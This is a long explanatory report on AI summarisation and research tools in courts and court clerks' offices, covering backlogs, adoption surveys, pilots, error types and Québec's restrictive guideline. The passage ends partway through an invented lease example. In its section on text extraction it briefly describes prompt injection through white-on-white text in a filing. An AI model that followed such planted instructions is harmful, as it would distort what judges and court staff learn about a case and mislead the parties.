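# AI summarisation and research tools in court clerks' offices: backlogs, reliability and testing

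## What the tools do and who in a court uses them

Courts in several countries have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for the paperwork that leads up to a decision, which a judge still makes. Some of the software sorts incoming documents and enters them in the court's records. Newer systems condense long documents into a page or two, answer questions about the law, or write first drafts of memos. Most of these newer systems run on large language models, programs that learn patterns from vast amounts of text and produce new text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next.

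Courts have taken an interest in these tools largely because of backlogs. A backlog is the stock of open cases waiting in a court, and it grows when more cases arrive than the court concludes. Some judges and administrators want courts to adopt the tools now, some would keep them away from the substance of cases, and others would allow particular uses under written court rules. The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it concerns measurable questions, such as how often the output is wrong and how often readers notice. It also matters whether a party can steer the output through a document it submits, and how much testing a court does before it relies on a product.

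### The people who handle a filing

A filing is any document a party submits to the court, from the complaint that opens a lawsuit to a one-page letter about a hearing date. Two different court jobs are called "clerk", and the people who hold them see a filing at different points.

Court clerks, called registry staff in some countries, receive, check, record and route case documents. They need not be lawyers, and they do not advise the judge on who should win. In Florida, the head of the office is an elected official with many other duties. The Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller's *Annual Budget* for fiscal year 2025 provides for about 685 full-time posts across court records, land records and the county's accounts. A law clerk is a lawyer who researches cases and drafts memos or orders for a judge, often for a year or two after law school. A research attorney does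 this work as a longer-term employee, often for several judges at once.

When one side files a motion, which is a request that the judge order something, the court clerk's office checks that the case number is right, that the filer has paid any fee, and that the public version contains nothing confidential. Staff then enter the motion on the docket, the running list of everything that has happened in the case, under a code for its type, and send it to the judge's chambers. There a law clerk or research attorney reads the motion and the other side's opposition, looks up the decisions both sides cite, and writes a memo on the facts and the law, usually with a recommendation. The judge reads the memo and as much of the filings as time allows, and in some US courts issues a tentative ruling, a provisional decision that the parties see before the hearing. After hearing argument, the judge decides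 and signs an order, which goes back to the court clerk's office for entry on the docket.

A busy judge may know a long exhibit only through someone else's description of it. This was true long before AI, and it is why summaries have so much influence in court.

### One motion of 200 pages

A motion for summary judgment asks the judge to decide a case without a trial because the facts that matter are not in dispute. In a contract case, the moving party might submit 25 pages of argument and 175 pages of exhibits, including the contract, emails and part of a deposition (sworn testimony that a lawyer takes before trial). In this example, the law clerk on the case has a summarisation tool, an AI system that condenses filings or a whole case file for court staff or judges. Products differ in detail, but most work in roughly the same way.

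The motion arrives through an electronic portal. The Fifteenth Judicial Circuit of Florida's *Electronic Filing of Documents* (2022), an administrative order for the court in Palm Beach County, implements a state rule requiring parties to file every document this way. If the party uploads the exhibits as a separate file under an unhelpful label, or someone attaches them to the wrong case number, the tool later receives 25 pages of argument without the supporting evidence, and its summary may still read perfectly well.

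Next, the software extracts the text from the file. A document created in a word processor normally has a text layer, which is machine-readable text that a person can search or copy. A scan is only an image, so character recognition software has to identify the letters from their shapes. Courts hold enormous numbers of scans. The Palm Beach office lists converting 75 million images into searchable documents among its achievements for fiscal 2024. Character recognition works well on clean print but less well on handwriting, faint photocopies and rubber stamps. It can misread $1,500 as $7,500, run two columns together, or miss a handwritten "not" in the margin of a contract. A text layer can also differ from what a person sees on the page. It may include words under a badly made redaction, or white type on a white background. White type is one way to carry out prompt injection, which means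 placing text in a document so that an AI system follows it as an instruction.

The software then cuts the text into passages, often of a few hundred words. At 300 words a page, the motion runs to 60,000 words, or 200 passages of 300 words. A cut can separate a rule from its exception, leaving a delivery deadline in one passage and the exemption for certain shipments in another. It can also separate a term from its definition. The contract may define "Goods" on its second page, and a passage from page 90 that depends on that definition will not include it.

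In retrieval, a system selects passages from a document store and passes them to the language model. A common method converts each passage and the user's question into long lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. If the law clerk asks when the buyer first complained, and the system passes on the 20 closest passages, the model works from a tenth of the motion. A terse email about a leaking pump may rank too low to be included. Many current models can take in 200 pages at once, so a tool that uses one may skip splitting the document into passages and retrieving them when it handles a single motion. Case files of many thousands of pages and databases of past decisions generally still need both steps.

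The model generates a summary from the text it receives and instructions about length and format. Every summary leaves things out, but an omission here means a material point in the source that is missing from the summary. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is output with no basis in any source. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of US federal judges in which one respondent described a colleague's experience with a transcript summary that included a witness who had never testified. The account is second-hand, but it illustrates this kind of error. Smaller changes are harder to spot, such as when an allegation becomes a fact, "may have known" becomes "knew", or one party's account of a contract is presented as its actual terms.

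Many products link sentences in the summary to pages in the source. The linked page may not support the sentence, and the link can lead to the wrong page, for instance when the sixty-first page of the file has the printed number 36.

The last step is the law clerk's own review. The clerk can catch a fabricated quotation by looking for it on the page, but can find an omission only by reading the filing, which is the work the tool should save. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes clerks more likely to miss both kinds of error.

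### Four tasks and what depends on them

The damage an AI error can do in a court varies a great deal with the task. Sorting and docketing filings is the most routine task, and some clerks' offices have automated much of it. The Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller reports that AI processed about 40% of the office's court filings in fiscal 2024. For civil cases, the office uses a system called LBX, which enters electronic filings on the docket "without clerk intervention". According to an appendix on the office's technology, automatic processing is limited to "specific and low risk documents" and is meant to free staff for more complex filings. In the criminal courts, clerks still review and validate every electronic filing, according to the office's budget report.

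Elsewhere in Florida, the clerk's office in Charlotte County uses software that checks new filings for errors and extracts the data needed for the docket. According to Smart Cities Connect, the system sends doubtful filings to staff and adds their corrections to its knowledge base. Staff review of doubtful filings will not catch those that the software misreads but does not flag.

Palm Beach offers some evidence on speed. Florida's standard is to complete 80% of docket entries in larger civil cases within three business days. The office fell to 74% in fiscal 2023, when lawyers rushed to file before a change in injury law, and recovered to 94% a year later. It credits automation and the cross-training of employees. But new cases of that type also fell by about 30% between the two years, from 17,016 to 11,986, so the software cannot account for all of the recovery.

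A docketing error may keep a motion off the judge's list or make a confidential document public. Staff can usually correct the entry once somebody notices, but they cannot recall a document that strangers have already read. Some of the work in a clerk's office also bears more directly on a person's rights. *Clerk's Office Recognized for Embracing AI* (2025), a short award notice from the Palm Beach County Clerk of the Circuit Court & Comptroller, lists the review of applications for indigency status among the office's uses of AI. That status can relieve a person of paying court fees up front, so an error in the review could keep someone out of court.

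A summary of the filings shapes how a law clerk or judge understands the facts in later work on the case. On a motion for summary judgment, the judge must often decide whether any evidence conflicts with the moving party's account, so a summary that omits one conflicting email can change the apparent answer even if every sentence in it is true. The risk is much smaller when the judge uses a summary to find the right part of a transcript and then reads that part.

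Courts use research tools, which in this report means AI systems that answer legal questions by finding and describing statutes and past decisions. Their document store is a legal database, which changes the kinds of errors they make. A tool may return a decision that a higher court has since overruled, or one from another state. Jaitley and colleagues point out that access to a database of real cases can guard against invented ones, but that wrong accounts of what a court held are harder to eliminate. Such errors are hard for a reviewer to spot because the case exists and the link works, so only a careful reading of the decision shows the mistake.

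Drafting memos and orders uses all of this and also requires a view about who should win. Whoever reads a memo can disagree with it. The same person may read a draft order, but once the judge signs it, it becomes the court's order, and the parties must obey it or appeal. Its reasons matter as well as its result, because a higher court will examine them on appeal and lawyers in later cases may quote them.

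### How many judges and staff use them

Jaitley and colleagues, most of them at Northwestern University, produced the best available figures for the United States. In December 2025 they emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 replied. The sample included bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges in proportion to their numbers.

About 62% of those judges had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Another 19.6% did so monthly and 19.6% rarely, while 38.4% never had. Westlaw's AI research features, which are part of a legal database that judges have used for decades, had the most users at 38.4%, ahead of ChatGPT at 28.6%. The 62% figure may be slightly too high. When asked later what they used AI for, 51% of the judges chose the answer that they did not use it in their work,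 and fifteen of these had already reported using one of the listed tools, some of them weekly.

Legal research was the most common specific use, at 30.0%, followed by document review at 15.5%. Counting all work on documents, including summaries and timelines, raised the document share to 31.8%. Only 1.8% of judges used AI to draft documents for filing in cases, such as orders and opinions, and only 2.7% used it to edit them. Another 4.5% said they used it to inform decisions. So the typical use at the end of 2025 was an occasional legal question in a familiar product, rather than the 200-page summary described above.

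Staff appear to use the tools more than judges do. According to the judges, others in their chambers used AI for legal research in 39.8% of cases, compared with 30.0% for the judges themselves, and for reviewing documents in 16.7%. But nobody asked the law clerks themselves, and one judge answered "I don't know" while another was not certain whether staff used any type of AI. Jaitley and colleagues think judges are more likely to miss such use than to imagine it, which would make the staff figures too low. For a court that wants to control its exposure, a judge not knowing what chambers staff use is a more immediate problem than an error of a few percentage points in these figures.

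The survey's 62% is only a rough indication of the share of the 1,738 judges who have used an AI tool, because just 112 of the 502 judges sampled replied. If the respondents were a random draw, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points in either direction for an answer that half of them gave. But that margin does not account for why the other 390 did not reply. Enthusiasts may have answered more readily, or judges who use AI may have preferred to keep quiet about it. The share of users in the sample would be 14% if none of the 390 had ever used a tool and 91% if all of them had, though neither extreme is plausible. Response rates also varied, from 33.7% of bankruptcy judges down to 11.8% of appeals judges, of whom only six replied. The survey also leaves out state courts, where most American judges sit.

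*Judicial use of generative AI*, from the National Center for State Courts (NCSC), a US court research and support organisation, draws on one-hour interviews with 13 state and federal judges in 10 states. A working group that includes NCSC held the interviews in October and November 2025. The judges sat on courts ranging from trial courts to courts of last resort, and all were early adopters. They named efficiency as the main benefit and described handing over repetitive, low-risk or administrative tasks. The working group also lists summarising rulings for the public and making drafts easier to read among the uses. All 13 judges said that judges must remain "the deciders".

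The thirteen volunteers were chosen for their enthusiasm, so their accounts can show which uses exist, but not how common any use is or whether it saved the time they believe it saved. Their agreement on human decision-making is still informative because they are the judges most at ease with the technology. NCSC's partner in the project, the Thomson Reuters Institute, also belongs to the company that sells Westlaw. Evidence about how a tool performs in a court has to come from other sources, such as the pilots that courts in Los Angeles and Québec have run.

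### Verification, validation and assurance

People arguing about reliance on these tools often confuse three kinds of checking. Verification means checking one output against its sources. One judge in the federal survey described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI system for a memo on the same question. Of the 11 cases it cited, 10 were fake. Checking the citations showed that the AI memo was unreliable, but it could not show how the system would perform on the next question. The judge did not know which system the clerk had used.

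Validation means testing whether a tool performs a stated task well enough, both before and during its use. NCSC's *Improving document processing with automation* describes how Texas courts introduced software that checks whether electronic filings meet the minimum standards for acceptance. The courts began with one case type, and at first the software got about 60% of its decisions right. Staff reviewed the decisions and fed back corrections, local data improved the models, and accuracy rose to almost 95%. The courts then extended the system to other case types. Staff gradually spent less time on review.

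The sequence is sensible, and the first figure shows why a court should not assume a new product is accurate. NCSC calls the last figure, 95%, better than human performance, but doesn't give the staff's error rate or say what went wrong in the remaining cases. The kind of error matters, because wrongly rejecting a filing on the day of a deadline is much worse than accepting one with a missing form. Software that checks filings well may also summarise them badly. The result can also go out of date. Siva Appavoo, whom NCSC acknowledges in its guide for state courts, told Thomson Reuters that the harder part comes after launch, when a court has to keep watching whether the data, the model or the work around them has changed.

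Assurance is all the evidence and controls that justify relying on a tool for a stated task. It includes verification and validation, limits on use, training, and someone with the authority to switch the system off. The Palm Beach office has several of the parts for its docketing software. It confines automatic processing to low-risk documents, and a quality team checks court records and reports error trends to managers. But its published court performance measures cover how quickly staff open cases and enter documents, and how much of the money owed they collect. To complete the assurance, the office would also need to know how often the software files a document under the wrong code and how long those errors go uncorrected.

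## The case for adopting them now: backlogs and staff time

Supporters of immediate adoption of AI tools argue that delay already harms litigants. People wait months or years for a hearing, and courts cannot recruit fast enough to catch up. Much of the work that holds cases back is reading and condensing long documents, which software can do in minutes. On this view, a court that refuses the software harms people who could have had a decision sooner, even though nobody will record their wait as an AI error.

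### The people who are waiting

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious criminal cases in England and Wales, had 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from 33,188 at the end of 2018, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026). Long waits have also become more common. The Law Society's *Mounting court backlogs continue to deny fair justice for all* (2026) reports that 21,002 cases, about a quarter of the total, had been open for a year or more at the end of 2025. By October 2026 the share was almost a third, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster* (2026). During the wait, memories fade and some witnesses give up. Defendants who are later acquitted spend that time under accusation, some of them in prison.

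The employment tribunals, which decide disputes between workers and employers, are further behind. About 70,000 single claims (those a worker brings alone rather than in a group) were open at the end of June 2026, according to the UK government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). That was 51% more than a year earlier, though the count may be about 3% too high. In the three months to June, the tribunals received 14,000 such claims and concluded 6,100. At that rate, they would need almost three years to clear the open claims even if nobody filed another.

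The harm delays do to people is clearest in appeals over social security benefits. Appeals that ended in the same quarter had taken 37 weeks on average. Among those that reached a hearing, the tribunal changed 60% of decisions in the claimant's favour, so most of these claimants had waited without support they should have had.

According to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*, about 300,000 new civil lawsuits are filed in US federal district courts each year, along with another 42,000 appeals. People without a lawyer file about a third of the total. These figures count new filings, so they do not show how many cases are waiting or whether judges are keeping up.

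### Whether hiring could keep up

Shlomo Klapper, a former law clerk at a federal appeals court, founded Learned Hand, a company whose AI clerk summarises motions and drafts memos and orders. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are trying it out. In CalMatters' *California Judges Are Testing a New AI Clerk* (2026), Klapper says that courts could perhaps hire more people, but that hiring is "not going to keep pace with the exponential increase that's coming". He proposes to "give every single judge and staff attorney their own AI clerk". He admits that his product may be biased, but argues that a court can test a machine for bias more easily than a person. That is a real advantage, since a court can run the same 500 old motions through a tool twice. But when the article came out in May 2026, Learned Hand had not released the results of its own tests.

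Klapper sells the remedy he recommends, and the official figures only partly support his account of the problem. Crown Court arrivals fell slightly, from 121,659 in 2024 to 120,693 in 2025. Single claims in the employment tribunals fit his account better, with arrivals up 28% in a year. But the number of single claims the tribunals concluded also fell, from 32,499 in 2022–23 to 26,377 in 2025–26, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Access to justice* (2026). In 2009–10 they concluded 65,018, more than today's arrivals of roughly 56,000 a year. Claims may be harder now, so the same number of judges might not conclude as many today. Still, the earlier figure suggests that part of the shortage is lost capacity, some of which money and recruitment could restore.

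The Crown Court has also reduced its backlog without these tools. In 2016, 2017 and 2018, it concluded more cases than it received. The Criminal Bar Association's *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026) reports that the backlog fell in the first quarter of 2026, for the first time since 2023. The fall came before the government announced its plan for AI legal assistants. By the end of June, the backlog had risen to a record high.

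In *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, dated 9 June 2026, the UK government promises assistants that will help legal professionals with research and case analysis in the Crown Court, to "cut the time victims have to wait for their day in court". Officials described them as digital paralegals that would summarise documents, look up precedents and manage case files, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court cases* (2026). Ministers hoped to save thousands of hours of preparation. The government's announcement puts the time saved by a separate tool, which transcribes probation officers' conversations with offenders, at the equivalent of 18,750 days a year. It gives no precise estimate for the Crown Court assistants, which will first be trialled in controlled settings.

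Senior judges have supported the idea with conditions. Baroness Carr, the lady chief justice and head of the judiciary in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee that she was "cautiously positive" and described "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". Law Gazette's *The lady chief justice says she expects 'enormous opportunities'* also quotes Ian Jeffery, the Law Society's chief executive, who said that technology cannot replace funding and more court staff, and ministers do not claim that it can. In October 2026 the new Justice Secretary, Alex Norris, repeated the maxim that justice delayed is justice denied. His department listed AI for scheduling cases alongside longer sentencing powers for magistrates, more virtual hearings and getting defendants to court on time.

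India's government also cites efficiency to justify its spending on court technology. According to IANS's *AI Legal Research Assistant Piloted to Aid Judges in India* (2026), the law minister Arjun Ram Meghwal told parliament on 31 July that the Legal Research Analysis Assistant was in pilot testing. The government's National Informatics Centre built it to help judges with research. A companion system that transcribes and translates judges' dictation is also being piloted. The national programme for digital courts has set aside 53.57 crore (about 536 million) rupees for AI and other new technology. The pilot shows that a large court system shares the aim of efficiency, but Meghwal's reply, as IANS reports it, gives no figures on accuracy or time saved to show whether the tool achieves it.

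### Filings that people write with AI

Some of the extra work may come from AI. Someone who once needed a lawyer or weeks of effort to write a complaint can now draft one in an evening with a chatbot, and the court has to process it whatever its merit.

The American evidence is strongest on how many people sue without a lawyer (pro se litigants). Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share of pro se plaintiffs rose from 11.33% before generative AI became widely available to 16.94% afterwards. *Pro Se Automation*, which excludes prisoners' cases, reports a rise from about 11% to 16.8% in fiscal 2025, unprecedented in 25 years of records.

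Evidence that AI caused the rise is much weaker. Cohen-Sasson searched complaints in civil rights and other statutory cases for stylistic signs of AI drafting, using older complaints to set the threshold. He flagged a net 13.9% of the later complaints that did not use a standard form. About a third of the later pro se share is growth since the earlier period, so on a rough comparison the flagged complaints would account for less than half of that growth, even if none of those plaintiffs would have sued without AI. The effect could be larger, because a chatbot can lead someone to sue without leaving a trace in the complaint.

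The commercial detector Pangram showed a steeper trend. According to The Decoder's *The AI justice gap solution is slowly turning into an existential paperwork nightmare*, researchers ran it on 1,600 randomly chosen federal complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, 3.5% of those from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. If the later 800 were spread evenly over the four periods from 2023 on, the last figure amounts to 36 complaints. The Decoder also reports that pro se filings in Vermont's federal court jumped from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all the growth came from petitions for orders against the US immigration service, so a dispute with one agency explains the jump at least as well as chatbots do.

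Some press figures cover much less than they seem to. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) cites a 49% rise in pro se employment lawsuits in 2025. The count comes from Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers. It covers only employment cases and cannot show how many of the plaintiffs used AI.

More lawsuits also need not mean proportionally more hours for judges. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* mentions data suggesting that courts dismiss AI-drafted lawsuits earlier and more often than others. An early dismissal takes less time than a trial, although someone still has to read the complaint. But The Decoder reports that cases with lawyers now generate 23% more docket entries each, so represented parties may also be adding to the workload.

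British judges have suspicions about AI's effect on caseloads but very little data. In June 2026 Mr Justice Chamberlain, who runs the court that hears challenges to decisions by public bodies, told court users he suspected that people without lawyers were using AI to file claims. Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, count 2,630 applications to that court in the first half of the year, against 3,647 in the whole of 2025. At that pace, the 2026 total would be about 44% higher than the 2025 total. (They give 36%, which matches the increase divided by the average of the two years.) They would be surprised by a large effect in this court, because they would expect AI to affect it less than complaint systems that are free or nearly free to enter.

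The president of the employment tribunals in England and Wales, Judge Barry Clarke, called the link between AI and more complex claims anecdotal and saw no obvious explanation for the rise in claims. His Scottish counterpart, Judge Susan Walker, reported a high volume of correspondence, mostly from people without lawyers and often written with AI. EconoTimes' *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings* (2026) gives both views. It also describes June 2026 guidance that lets tribunals limit the documents they consider in applications for interim relief, because AI-written submissions there are often too long or unfocused. However, Baroness Carr's judges have told her that they found AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers "more helpful" than the rest. Both accounts could be true, since a chatbot can make a confused claim better organised but also much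 longer.

Tomlinson and Meers wrote in *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?* (March 2026) that it was not clear "if, where, or to what extent" AI was responsible for rising caseloads. The later figures make an effect more plausible but don't establish its size. A court can also respond to long filings by enforcing page limits, which is cheaper than buying summarisation software and gives parties a reason to write less.

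### How much time the tools have saved

Measurements of time saved are rare, but one comes from just outside the courts. In 2024 the Home Office, the UK department that decides asylum claims, tried two AI tools with its caseworkers. One summarises transcripts of asylum interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers caseworkers' questions using the department's notes on conditions in claimants' home countries. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had each tool with others who did not.

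Staff with summaries took on average 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts, which implies that the comparison group took about 72 minutes. The search tool saved 37 minutes a case, 12 before the interview and 25 during the writing of the decision. In a sample of decisions from each pilot, the department's quality reviewers upheld similar proportions with and without the tool.

The 23-minute saving excludes the time technical specialists took to check every summary before a caseworker saw it, which the Home Office does not report. The specialists withdrew 9% of summaries as inaccurate or incomplete. For 100 transcripts, the remaining 91 summaries at 23 minutes each save 2,093 minutes, or about 21 minutes per transcript. If a specialist needed 10 minutes to check each summary, the net saving would be about 11 minutes per transcript, and a 21-minute check would cancel it out. A specialist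 who read each transcript at the comparison group's pace would take more than three times as long as the summary saved.

The department could drop the specialists' check in everyday use, but caseworkers would then have to catch the faulty summaries themselves. Norris (2026), then a Home Office minister, said in a written answer to parliament, *Asylum: Artificial Intelligence*, that the summary tool had become operational on 27 April and that caseworkers must still read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they follow that rule, the tool can save time only by helping them find their way around a transcript or remember a case they have put aside. The pilot measured how long the review took but not how much of the transcript anyone read, so it cannot show whether caseworkers saved time in these ways or by reading less, which would break the rule.

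Other features of the pilot limit how far a court can rely on it. Caseworkers reported their own times, and the department chose offices that were available, without trying to make them representative. The summary pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. Some interviewees said the summaries saved little time because they gave no page references. Adding references would be an easy way to make checking faster. Language models have improved a great deal since 2024, so a newer tool might produce fewer faulty summaries, but the time saved would still depend on how long checking takes.

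Open Rights Group, a UK campaign organisation, argues that verification often increases the workload and that errors in asylum summaries may add to court backlogs. Knowing how many hours the specialists spent would help to settle the first point. Further details of the evaluation may stay private for some time, because the ICO, the UK's information regulator, ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the department could withhold information about the pilots that a member of the public had requested.

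### From saved minutes to shorter queues

Even a confirmed time saving may not shorten the queue. Suppose a court receives 100 cases a month and has enough judge time to conclude only 95, so its backlog grows by five a month. If a tool cuts the judge time per case by 5%, the same hours cover 95 ÷ 0.95 = 100 cases, and the backlog stops growing but doesn't shrink. The table follows an initial backlog of 1,000 cases over a year.

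| Situation | Cases arriving per month | Cases concluded per month | Backlog after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 100 | 95 | 1,060 |
| Tool saves 5% of judge time per case | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Same saving, but courtrooms or lawyers are the limit | 100 | 95 | 1,060 |
| Same saving, and cheaper filing raises arrivals by 5% | 105 | 100 | 1,060 |
| Tool saves 10% of judge time per case | 100 | 105.6 | 933 |

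Even with a 10% saving, the court would need 15 years to clear the original 1,000 cases. Stopping the backlog from growing would still help, because otherwise 60 more people would join the queue every year.

Saving 5% of judge time is harder than it sounds, because reading is only part of a judge's work on a case and a summarisation tool saves little time in the hearing itself. If the tool cut reading time by 32%, as in the Home Office pilot, reading would have to make up about 16% of all judge time per case to produce a 5% saving. If checking the summaries took up half of the time saved, reading would have to make up about 31%. Saving a law clerk's time shortens the queue only if the judge was waiting for the clerk's memo, or if the clerk can take over some of the judge's work.

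The Crown Court closely resembles the example. In 2025 it received 120,693 cases and concluded 114,490, or 95 for every 100 received. But judges' reading time is far from the only limit on how many cases it concludes. Of the 7,766 trials scheduled for April to June 2026, 44% went ahead, 31% were no longer needed, typically because the defendant pleaded guilty or the prosecution dropped the case, and 25% were postponed. The postponed share reached 36% in 2022, when criminal barristers stopped work in a dispute over fees. Summarisation tools cannot prevent postponements caused by a missing barrister or a defendant who has not arrived from prison.

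The AI assistant for listing, the work of giving cases a date and a courtroom, is therefore the less ambitious part of the British plan but the more promising one for the backlog. The UK government's *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system* announced it in February 2026. The June plan describes a tool that would help judges identify cases that are ready for trial and group similar hearings. If it reduced wasted trial dates, it would directly ease the bottleneck, and a wrong suggestion would usually lead to a lost hearing date rather than distort the judge's view of the evidence.

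In the employment tribunals, savings of this size would make little difference. Cutting the time per case by 5% would raise the number of single claims concluded each quarter from 6,100 to about 6,400, while 14,000 arrive. To stop the backlog growing, the tribunals would have to conclude 2.3 times as many claims as they do now.

Faster work at one stage can also lengthen the queue at the next. Appeals to the immigration tribunal rose steeply from late 2023 because the Home Office was working through its backlog of old asylum claims. By June 2026 the tribunal had 156,000 open cases, 48% more than a year earlier, and the average appeal took 65 weeks. The rise began before the AI pilots, so the tools did not cause it. But if the tools help caseworkers to refuse claims faster, some of the waiting will move from the Home Office to the tribunal.

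### Testing under pressure

Backlogs create demand for summarisation tools, but they also make it harder to test the tools and check their output. To test a tool, a court needs experienced people to compare its summaries with the filings, and those people already have too many filings to read. A manager under pressure has good reason to shorten the pilot, accept the first encouraging result and count the saved hours in next year's staffing plan. After that, the court would have to find more staff to restore a slower check. Staff with a long backlog also have less time to review each summary.

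Monitoring can fall behind use, as it did with the asylum tool. The Home Office's evaluation recommended fixing the tool's limitations before a full rollout and monitoring it continuously in the early stages. When Norris reported that the tool was operational, the arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out". The department's general quality checks on interviews and decisions do not measure how often a summary omits something.

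Backlog pressure has influenced which cases people in Riverside County want to use the tool on next. According to CalMatters, Klapper suggested that the court begin with a common civil motion and "then expand quickly once we earn our stripes", and asked for a list of the work that caused the most pain. For criminal cases, the court pointed to those with the largest paper records, including petitions by prisoners challenging death sentences. Jason Galkin, the court's chief executive, said that the court had set no criteria for expansion because it might not happen. Summarising the largest files could save the most time, but those summaries also take longest to check in full, and an omission in a death penalty case could do irreparable harm. It would be easier to agree on criteria before anyone at the court depends on the tool.

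Some officials have so far resisted the rush to adopt these tools. The Indian research assistant was still being tested in July, and the British government says its Crown Court assistants must satisfy judges and lawyers before any rollout.

### Staff who use AI anyway

Supporters of early adoption reply that if a court waits for better tests, staff with long queues will use the chatbots on their phones anyway. A law clerk might paste a confidential filing into a public chatbot, and the court would have no record of it, no agreement on what happens to the data and no idea how accurate the chatbot is. With an approved tool, the court can test the product and keep a log of who used it.

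Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption* reports that judges in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, have no approved AI tools. Judge Nichole Patton says her colleagues are seeing filings that look AI-written and contain invented facts, and that some judges lack law clerks to review them thoroughly. She does not know whether any of the judges use AI. The article also reports that New Jersey's courts built an internal tool on a commercial language model, kept the data inside the judiciary's own systems and offered training from the start. The number of users grew from 11 in early 2025 to more than 2,000.

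Neither example measures unofficial use. Patton describes what a court does not know about its judges, and that gap is serious, but it does not prove that they are using chatbots. The federal survey by Jaitley and colleagues did not question staff, so it cannot fill the gap. Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge, told Law360 that judges exploring public tools seemed to her "a minority, and it's shrinking". New Jersey's growth shows that court staff want an approved tool, but some of the 2,000 may still use others, and some may never have used AI at work until the court offered it. Anonymous surveys of staff before and after a launch would show how much unofficial use the approved tool replaces.

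The reply also justifies less adoption than its supporters sometimes want. If the danger is that clerks will paste transcripts into a public chatbot, a court can address it by giving them a secure tool that finds passages in transcripts, and wait to use AI for memos and draft orders.

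## The case for keeping AI out of the substance of a case

People who hold the restrictive view accept tools that find a passage in a transcript or correct a judge's spelling, but they object to software that helps decide which facts matter, what the evidence proves or how the court explains its decision. In their view, that work is judging, and the parties have a right to a human who does it and answers for it.

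### What Québec's courts told their judges

The main official text for this view is a joint guideline on generative AI that Québec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced on 4 September 2026. The newspaper La Presse had reported in March that a Québec judgment cited cases that did not exist. The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026) describes AI as only a possible cause of those citations, but reports that the episode added to the judges' sense of urgency.

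In *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec recommend that judges not use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, deciding the outcome or drafting any part of their reasons. Under strict conditions, judges may consider using it to correct or translate texts they have written (except draft judgments), carry out administrative tasks, find information in a specific document or arrange facts they have already identified chronologically. They must check everything against the source, and should not use it when in doubt.

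In the announcement *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), the courts' four chief judges wrote that generative AI cannot do the judging, "même en partie" (even in part). The courts say that it has neither judgment nor conscience, that it cannot understand the human context of a case, and that nobody can hold it to account. They also have a practical reason, since none of them yet has its own approved, secure tool, although the Superior Court has tried some out with volunteer judges.

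The claim about what AI cannot understand may soon be out of date, because the models keep improving. The point about accountability should last longer, because even a model that summarised as well as the best law clerk in the province would have taken no oath and would have no duty to the parties.

The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026), in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision*, defends the guideline on constitutional grounds. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms guarantees anyone charged with an offence a hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal, and she thinks a system whose inner workings even its designers cannot see has no place where that guarantee applies. The guarantee covers people facing charges, so it does not settle what a judge may do in a contract case.

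The guideline is also addressed only to judges, although law clerks do much of the reading. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Lawyer survey*, received replies from 21 of Canada's 51 courts, and only three said they had rules on law clerks' use of generative AI. Québec's Court of Appeal had barred judges, law clerks and other staff from using AI legal software after several of its judges tested products for a few weeks and developed numerous concerns. The Superior Court has no policy for its support staff because the provincial government employs them. One of its judges could therefore follow the guideline fully and still read a memo that someone else had prepared with a chatbot.

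British Columbia's Court of Appeal has specified in more detail what its law clerks may do. They may use a search tool that turns a question into search terms and returns a list of cases, but not one that writes an analytical memo. They may also read the AI-generated case summaries on CanLII, a Canadian legal database, to check whether a case is relevant, but may not cite the summaries.

### Why a summary can settle the case

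Choosing what to leave out of a summary requires some idea of what matters in the case. In his lecture *All the Right Notes* (2026), Justice Lee of the Federal Court of Australia describes judgment as including the capacity "to distinguish the important from the merely available". If he is right, whoever writes the summary has already done part of the judge's work.

In an invented dispute, a bakery's lease lets the tenant renew for five years by giving the landlord written notice by 1 March, but does not say whether an email counts. On 27 February the tenant emails, "We will be staying for the next five years, provided we can agree on the rent." The landlord answers, "Glad to hear it." A formal letter of renewal reaches him on 3 March. He rejects it as late and asks the court to order the tenant out.

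One summary of the file might read: "The lease required written notice of renewal by 1 March. The landlord received the tenant's letter of renewal on 3 March. In late February the parties had exchanged emails that mentioned the rent." Based on this summary, the landlord should win.

Another might read: "On 27 February, before the deadline, the tenant wrote to the landlord that it would be staying for the next five years. The landlord replied that he was glad to hear it. A formal letter of renewal followed on 3 March." In this version, the tenant seems to have renewed in time.

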